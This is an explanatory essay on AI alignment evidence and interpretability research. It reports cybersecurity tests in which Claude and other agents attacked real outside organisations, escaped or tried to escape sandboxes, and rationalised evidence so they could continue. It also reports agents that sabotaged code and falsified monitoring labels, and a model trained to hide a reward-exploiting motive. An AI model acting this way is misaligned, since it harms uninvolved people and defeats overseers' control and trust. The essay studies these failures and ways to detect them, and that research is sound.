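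This is good evidence that developers can teach a model the values behind its behaviour, and not only the behaviour. It doesn't prove that the models hold those values deeply. After the constitution training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully identified with the character. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

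### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, two months after *Teaching Claude Why* appeared, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It later found another case, bringing the total to four incidents across seven runs. These involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test set-up had left them connected. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

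The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in late July. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, says the attempts failed and did no known harm. It also says the institute is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

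Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were part of a simulation. It changed its mind after studying Mythos 5 more closely. Researchers reran the model from various points in the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 shown the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

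The other models failed differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. The research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it kept going. Whether it did harm therefore depended partly on chance, as Hägele and colleagues would predict, though the attacks themselves were clearly purposeful.

In every case the model was trying to complete the task the testers had set. Anthropic found no other goals, no cooperation between agents and no attempts to hide what they had done, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. These findings partly support Heylighen, who argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models get their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. He infers that rogue AI is not the real problem, but these agents attacked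 people who had nothing to do with the test without needing any such drive.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1

Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation to compare its models. One test measured how often a model took a severely harmful action during a cybersecurity exercise. Another, set in ordinary programming work, measured how often a model tried to escape its sandbox, the closed-off computer environment it was supposed to stay in.

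| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The percentages for harmful actions are probably higher than in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was a simulation.

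Mythos 5 seems to have been so much worse partly because Anthropic left out some early exercises that rewarded a model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. Anthropic trained one version with these exercises and one without, and released the version without them, which employees found much more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a point midway through Mythos 5's training, with a wider range of such exercises. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

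Anthropic also compared its production models on twelve simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. On the same ten-point scale, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Such a large fall suggests that making models more capable does not inevitably produce these faults. It is less certain how much of the improvement would carry over to real work, because all of these tests were simulations.

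Models' traits do not all improve together. According to Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1, the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

### Mostly human faults

Most of this misbehaviour looks like a distorted version of human values, or like intended values that gave way under pressure. People also value some nationalities above others, imitate villains and persuade themselves that a rule doesn't apply to them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents from several developers that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used in monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. A person with a strong conscience might also coach a whistleblower. On this evidence, Barnett and colleagues' phrase "human drives" fits current models better than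 Yudkowsky and Soares's "alien drives".

Reward-seeking is the best candidate for a value that seems less human. Few people would attack an outside company to improve their score on an exercise. But training rewarded high scores, so even this goal is closely related to the one the developers had in mind. It fits poorly with the idea that an AI's goals will have nothing to do with human purposes.

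However, these methods are better at finding human-looking values than unfamiliar ones. People chose the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, so the questions covered only things that had occurred to them. If the barn-painting AI had come to like smooth arm movements, no question about kayaks or poverty would have revealed it. A taste like that might affect behaviour only when the system had options it never had in training, as with people and sucralose. The results are therefore strong evidence against current models having wholly unrelated values, but much weaker evidence against their having a few odd preferences mixed in with the familiar ones.

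### What carries over to more capable models

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that tests of ability establish a lower bound, since a model that completes a task can do at least that much. Similarly, in tests of values, one attack on a real company proves that a model will attack in some circumstances, while good behaviour proves much less. A model that behaves well in all 150 runs of a test could still have a failure rate as high as 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and even that limit applies only to situations like the ones tested. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution, and its pre-release tests gave no warning of what Mythos 5 would do.

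There is also no clear trend to extend to superintelligence. Mythos 5 behaved worse than weaker, earlier models, and its successors behaved better. Across these models, the details of training seem to have affected behavior more than ability did. That is good news for developers who can find and correct their mistakes, but it also means that good results from one model don't guarantee that the next will be safe.

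Greater ability could also make the tests less useful. Anthropic expects that models' actions may at some point become too sophisticated for its tests to simulate realistically. The number of agents may matter too. Each of Anthropic's four incidents involved a single agent, but companies now run hundreds together. In April 2026 Anthropic researchers reported that teams of agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone, so a model that passes every test by itself may behave worse in a team.

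## Why neural networks are hard to understand, and attempts to take them apart

Tests show only how a model behaves in situations that its testers thought of. If researchers could read a model's goals from its weights and activations, they would depend on tests much less. A language model is a "black box" in only some senses of the phrase, though people often say that nobody can read its goals because neural networks are black boxes.

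### What "black box" means

In one sense, a black box is a device that people can study only through its inputs and outputs, because they can't see inside it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private, so Claude and ChatGPT are black boxes in this sense to their users. The companies themselves can read every weight and activation, change any of them and run the model again, so the models are not black boxes to them.

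The developers lack an explanation for their model's behaviour. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes imagines a model that reliably answers "apple" to a certain prompt. It might take decades of work to give a satisfying reason why it doesn't answer "banana". By contrast, if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers can probably work out why fairly quickly. Programmers who know the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, can often explain its behaviour in minutes.

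The two meanings are easy to confuse. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and later told the UK Parliament the same. Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of models, responded that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. One of the firm's partners later admitted the claim wasn't true, according to Yudkowsky and Soares's online page *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*.

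### Pope and Belrose's white-box argument

"AI is easy to control", an essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, argues that AI systems are white boxes and human brains are black boxes. Parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, with rewards, punishments and good examples, yet most people turn out reasonably well. Developers have much better tools. Gradient descent can adjust every weight in a network, which nobody can do to a brain. Developers also control everything the model reads, and they can wipe its memory of an experiment and repeat it exactly. Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

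Nate Soares replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what is going on in them. Pope answered in the discussion below the post that Soares had missed the point, because the white-box argument is about control, and gradient descent works even if the person using it has no idea how the network functions.

Pope is right that developers can shape a model they can't explain, since they do it every time they train one. But gradient descent changes the weights only to improve a score. In the earlier medical example, the model that told the truth and the model that said whatever its developers would reward both got full marks. Being able to adjust every weight wouldn't have helped the developers choose between them, but an explanation of how each model chose its answers would have.

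Pope and Belrose have a partial answer. If an AI were secretly planning to kill people, the circuitry for the plan would not improve its score, so they expect gradient descent to dismantle it and reuse the parts. Byrnes points out that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, though he suspects this is because brains learn desires by a cruder method than gradient descent. The answer works best if the plan contributes nothing to performance, and is weaker for a schemer, an AI whose hidden goal is its reason for performing well in training.

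### Parents, DNA and Deep Blue

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI engineers to parents who can't tell from a baby's DNA how it will behave. They mean that engineers have access to a network's internals but can't explain its behavior from them. AI Frontiers adds that biologists can link particular genes to particular traits but would struggle to predict from someone's whole genome how they would act in a wide range of conditions.

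Yudkowsky and Soares also contrast language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained every number in it, because they wouldn't have put one in without knowing what it did. A language model's developers know the arithmetic that turns its input into its output, but this is the wrong kind of explanation. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears, not atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the study of models' insides is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be, a range so wide that it shows little more than that they think there is a long way to go.

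The DNA comparison understates how easy it is to experiment on a network. Researchers routinely change part of a model and see the effect a second later, which parents can't do with a child's DNA. Yudkowsky describes a demonstration by the research lab Transluce, using a small Llama model that wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. The researchers found strong activations linked to the September 11 attacks, to dates and to Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model got the answer right.

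Yudkowsky applauded, but he noted that fixing the same mistake in a five-line computer program would have been trivial.

### Neurons with several jobs

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network by its internal workings. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), researchers usually divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. By the paper's standard, they understand a network if they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

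The obvious parts to start with are the neurons, the simple units inside each layer. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and becomes more or less active depending on the total. A network would be much easier to explain if each neuron stood for one thing. Some do, but others respond to several unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they can't tell from the activity of one alone which kind of input the network is processing.

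Neurons with a clear meaning seemed to be rare in language models. In 2023 an OpenAI project had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity.

### Three features in two neurons

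*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) examines a possible reason neural networks are hard to understand. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can keep track of more features (properties of the input, such as being in Korean) than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across several neurons.

The smallest interesting case has three features and two neurons. The activity of the two neurons can be drawn as a point on a flat graph, with one neuron on each axis. Each feature then gets a direction on the graph, and the three directions are as far apart as possible when the angle between them is 120 degrees:

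- Feature A points to (1, 0).
- Feature B points to (−1/2, √3/2), or about (−0.5, 0.87).
- Feature C points to (−1/2, −√3/2), or about (−0.5, −0.87).

The network reads how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each neuron's activity by the feature's matching coordinate and adding the results. Suppose only A is present, at strength 1, so the neurons' activities are (1, 0). The reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, which is correct. The reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for C is also −0.5, although both should be 0. The network can remove this interference by setting negative readings to zero, a standard operation in neural networks.

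The trick fails when several features are present together.

| Features present at strength 1 | Activity of the two neurons | Readings of A, B and C | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features present, each appears at half its real strength, and with all three, the network can't detect any of them. Superposition is therefore useful only for features that seldom occur together. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 1% of the cases where at least one is present. If each is present half the time, the figure is 57%.

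Most of the things a language model might need to recognise are absent from any given sentence, so collisions should be rare. Large models also have thousands of dimensions instead of two, which leaves room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. The interference between any two of them can be much smaller than one half.

In the example, the first neuron responds to all three features and the second responds to B and C, so both are polysemantic. The network would be easy to understand for someone who knew the three directions, but confusing for anyone who studied the neurons one at a time.

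But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, a network has as many neurons as features, but the features don't line up with the neurons. In a network with two neurons, one feature might make both more active, while another makes the first more active and the second less. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features are at right angles and never interfere. Toy models show that superposition can happen, but not how much of the polysemanticity in a large model it explains.

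### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a neural network represents features as directions in its activation space, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing the features in advance. For several years their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second neural network trained on the activations of the first.

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place in the network. Each recording is a list of numbers, x.
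2. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, converts x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f. It sets negative strengths to zero.
3. The second half, the decoder, has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds them up to get x̂, a reconstruction of the original activations.
4. Training adjusts both halves to make the loss below as small as possible.
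5. Researchers, or another language model, look at the passages where a feature is strongest and describe what they have in common. They can then strengthen or suppress the feature to check whether the model's output changes as the description predicts.

A common form of the loss is:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

- ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction.
- Σ fᵢ is the sum of all the feature strengths.
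- λ is a number that the researchers choose. A higher λ leads to fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

The three-feature example shows why the second term is necessary. When only A is present, the neurons are at (1, 0), and the strengths 1, 0, 0 reconstruct that point perfectly. But so do the strengths 2, 1, 1, because B and C together cancel out one unit of A. The first set adds up to 1 and the second to 4, so the first set, which is correct, has the smaller penalty. This pressure to leave most features at zero makes the autoencoder sparse.

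Training rewards short lists of features that rebuild the activations well. It doesn't test whether the language model uses those features, and researchers have no list of the true features to compare them with.

### What the features revealed and what they left out

The first results were encouraging. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used the method to look for the directions that superposition predicts. After similar work on a small model, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* suggested that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

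Sparse autoencoders later helped researchers find things they hadn't known to look for. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, by Nanda's team at DeepMind, lists several: a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person or thing, signs that a model was planning ahead, and a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

However, the reconstruction is never perfect. To measure how much it leaves out, researchers replace x with x̂ in the language model and see how much worse the model gets. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this to GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features therefore describe a noticeably weaker model than the real one, and a rare but dangerous tendency could be in the missing part.

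### DeepMind's test

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful despite these flaws. They tried to detect prompts from people who wanted help with something harmful, and compared the autoencoders with a much simpler method called a linear probe. A probe multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results. Training on labelled examples sets the numbers.

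They trained both methods on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of different kinds. Some test prompts contained harmful requests wrapped in unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a nasty passage in capital letters. Smith and colleagues expected the autoencoder to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

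Instead, the linear probe did better, and was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when the researchers trained them on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder was losing relevant information.

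Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. If so, the autoencoder might be working properly while the probe mixes many concepts. The autoencoder helped them notice that formatting, such as a closing bracket, revealed which dataset some prompts came from. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could spot such problems about as well.

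A probe's success is only partly reassuring about hidden goals. Researchers need examples of what they want to detect to train a probe, and they have no examples of a superintelligence hiding its plans. DeepMind's team still thinks sparse autoencoders are powerful for finding things researchers didn't expect, but recommends building a dataset once researchers know what they want to study.

### DeepMind's change of aims

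After these results, the DeepMind team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. At the end of November 2025 it announced a larger change. It had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would use whatever method worked on safety-relevant problems that it could measure on current models. Nanda (2025) described this in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a move from ambitious goals to ones that experiments can check. He had already said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

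The team thought it had wasted much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. It could reduce the error but didn't know how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. It described nearly complete reverse-engineering as still far out of reach, though it couldn't rule out success with more time and investment.

A commenter objected that people rarely make great discoveries by working backwards from a practical goal, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to keep doing it, but thinks too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it. They disagree about how researchers should divide their time, which doesn't settle whether a full explanation is possible.

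Other researchers have continued to develop the method. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work on a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

### Cammarata's case for single neurons

Researchers retreated from complete explanation partly because they believed that neurons were hopelessly tangled. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly aren't. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the view he now rejects. He began OpenAI's project to explain GPT-2's neurons, and in 2019 he and Chris Olah found the best-known example of superposition in an image model.

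In that example, a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Researchers thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that nothing in those layers reads that combination of neurons, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second example with the right structure.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%, with the same training data and number of weights. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. The small ones used broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together as superposition would predict.

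Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that develop new uses from old ones. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its uses were unrelated.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts each as a separate pole. The 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, which counted neurons whose activity a short explanation could largely predict, because the new figure depends on a judgment about what counts as one job.

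Cammarata calls the essay informal and the language-model audits preliminary, and says the percentages change with how many weak activations he includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. About 97% of neurons in the sets he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small. He included an overall score mainly because early readers wanted one.

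Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has talked with Goodfire about acquiring it or forming a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Other evidence and the critics

Researchers outside Goodfire had reached a similar result months earlier, in January 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a language model's neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from a sparse autoencoder. If so, researchers can sometimes work without the autoencoder and avoid losing the information that its reconstruction leaves out.

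Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It argues that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that those descriptions help predict when they will be active. To test sparsity, the researchers kept only the most active neurons for each token and switched off the rest. The model they tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen subnetworks, the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

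inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that these sparsity figures come from a single model. The critique applies the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that the model needs for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number it needs is about 20 times as high. Even if every neuron has a clear label, an explanation of one prediction by a large model could involve far more of them.

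testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, accepts much of Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. The essay also recalls why people wanted interpretability in the first place, which was to explain and anticipate bad behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A neuron's description comes from text that researchers have already run through the model, so it may be least reliable in exactly those situations.

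In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons do as well as what activates them. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's running calculation, and a more active neuron adds more of it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which connects two inputs that otherwise seem unrelated.

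Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts seem to be spread across neurons, because researchers usually have to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. But most of the neurons involved stand for something related to the fact, so researchers can still follow how the model recalls it.

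In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, similar to DeepMind's result with autoencoders. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by further training. Examining neurons also showed that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge appear to hide it instead, which a test of behaviour alone could easily have missed.

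### A permanent property or a gap in tools

Much of the opacity that seemed built into neural networks now looks like a result of inadequate tools. Researchers had poor ways of describing neurons, and they generalised from a few confusing examples. If Cammarata's results on InceptionV1 hold up, opacity also depends on how a network is designed. Engineers accidentally made networks easier to understand while trying to make them learn better, so they might make further improvements if they tried. They could also make networks harder to understand if a less legible architecture turned out to be more capable.

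Labelling the parts is still a long way from Sharkey and colleagues' standard of predicting what a network will do on any input. A person can understand every line of a large computer program and still be surprised by what it does, because its behaviour depends on how the lines interact. Attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another, can also have several jobs, like neurons. Nobody has yet taken a large model apart and listed its goals, and a goal might not correspond to any one neuron or feature.

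Some of what a network learns may also be unfamiliar to people. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. People would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves. Researchers recognised the method only afterwards, and they could do so because mathematicians already knew about Fourier transforms. A system much better than people at science might use ideas that people have not yet discovered.

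AI could do much of the labelling, and Cammarata hopes to have agents run experiments on huge numbers of neurons. People would then have to trust the agents' explanations, though they could check some by testing whether they predict when a neuron is active. Soares agrees that people could probably work out what is going on inside AI systems eventually, but he expects that what they learned would first help them make the systems more capable.

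There is no good evidence that neural networks will always be opaque, or that researchers will learn to understand them before someone builds a dangerous system. But researchers may not need a complete explanation. DeepMind's probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly without anyone knowing how the model represented it, and a similarly crude method might be enough to detect a dangerous goal.

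## What a model's activations, written reasoning and tests reveal

Developers can look for a dangerous goal in a model's activations, its written reasoning, or its behaviour during tests. They don't need a complete explanation of the network to do this, just as a doctor can find a fever without knowing how the body regulates heat.

### Turning activations into sentences

The linear probes that did well in DeepMind's test each detect one property, such as whether a prompt is harmful, and researchers have to choose that property in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explains activations in ordinary English without researchers having to choose what to look for.

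Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so there are no right answers to train on. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, got round this by testing whether a second model could rebuild the activation from the description alone. If it can, the description must contain much of the information that was in the activation. They call the pair of models a natural language autoencoder, and they train it as follows:

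1. They run the model they want to study on a passage of text and record its activation at one word, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The recording is a list of numbers, h.
2. A describer, which starts as a copy of the studied model, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. A rebuilder, which starts as a copy of the studied model's earlier layers, reads the description without access to h and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
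4. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the two lists, ‖h − ĥ‖². Gradient descent adjusts the rebuilder to bring ĥ closer to h, and reinforcement learning gives the describer a higher reward for a smaller error.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to illustrate the idea. Suppose a model's activation is (0.6, 0.8) while it reads about Korean kings.

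| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "A recipe" | (0.8, −0.6) | 2.00 |
| "A history book" | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.17 |
| "A history of Korean kings" | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.01 |

The last description earns the highest reward, so the describer becomes more likely to write descriptions like it.

To measure overall success, the researchers compare the average error with the error they would get by guessing the average activation every time:

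FVE = 1 − (average error of the rebuilt activations) / (average error of guessing the average)

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the descriptions capture enough to cut the squared error to 30% of what guessing would give, but the typical distance from the real activation is still about 55% as large (the square root of 0.3).

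This procedure doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to a person. When the researchers started with plain copies of the studied model, the describer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. So they first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. After this training, the describer tended to write in English. But its descriptions began as one Claude model's guesses about another, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

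The describer and rebuilder might also have developed a private code that looked like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French before giving them to the rebuilder. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers think enough further training would probably produce such a code.

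An accurate description could still be about something that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. To test this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese, ran the old and new descriptions through the rebuilder, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time and garbled some of the lines, but it shows that the description had captured part of a plan the model was using.

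### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the user's mention of vodka to champagne, and the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the vodka came up. The model seemed to persist in treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

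In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. They also referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch and had not been planning to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, confirmed that the model had calculated the answer in advance.

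These cases were useful because the auditors didn't have to know what they were looking for, and nobody would have thought to build a probe for a belief such as "the user is secretly Russian".

The researchers also ran a harder test, closer to the search for a dangerous goal. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier team had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The researchers then asked an AI agent to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour.

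Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without access to the model's training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools, and sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. A typical successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of this as a known bias of the scoring system.

This is direct evidence against the strong version of the opacity claim, that no available method can detect a dangerous goal. But the model had learned its motive from documents that described it, which probably made the motive easier to put into words. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general motive behind them. An auditor who doesn't know there is a motive to find wouldn't know which layer to choose.

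### How far to trust the descriptions

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims like this against the text and found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. They therefore look for repeated themes instead of relying on any single sentence.

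But researchers can check these claims only because they have the text that the model was reading. Finding hidden goals depends on claims about what the model believed or intended, and researchers have no such record to check those against. The describer is also a large neural network that nobody can fully explain, and it might infer something plausible that was never in the activation.

Some information may be impossible to put into words. Researchers can train a model to have a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes its behaviour, and the model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it. If a model developed a goal during reinforcement learning that no human text had described, a describer might miss it or translate it into the nearest familiar idea. This would be a serious problem if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training produces strange preferences,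 and a much smaller one if models mostly have human-like faults.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because the describer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. The researchers consider it impractical for whole transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The runs in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents lasted many hours, so anyone using the method on one would have to choose which moments to examine.

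### The Jacobian lens

A method that needs less compute produces single words instead of sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts that a model is poised to put into words, whether or not it does so.

A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the numbers in an activation, and the outputs determine which words the model will use. If raising one number by 0.01 raises the score for "Paris" by 0.02, the table's entry for that pair is 2. The researchers average these tables over many positions in text to get one table for each layer. They can then multiply any activation by its layer's table to see which words it makes more likely.

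Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the name "J-space" for the patterns that the lens picks out. Claude can report what is in its J-space when asked what it is thinking about, and it can think about a concept there on request without writing the word. This makes the lens useful for finding reasoning that a model leaves out of its answer. But the J-space is only a small part of the network's processing. The rest is automatic and the model is less able to report it, and a habit there could affect behaviour without appearing in the lens.

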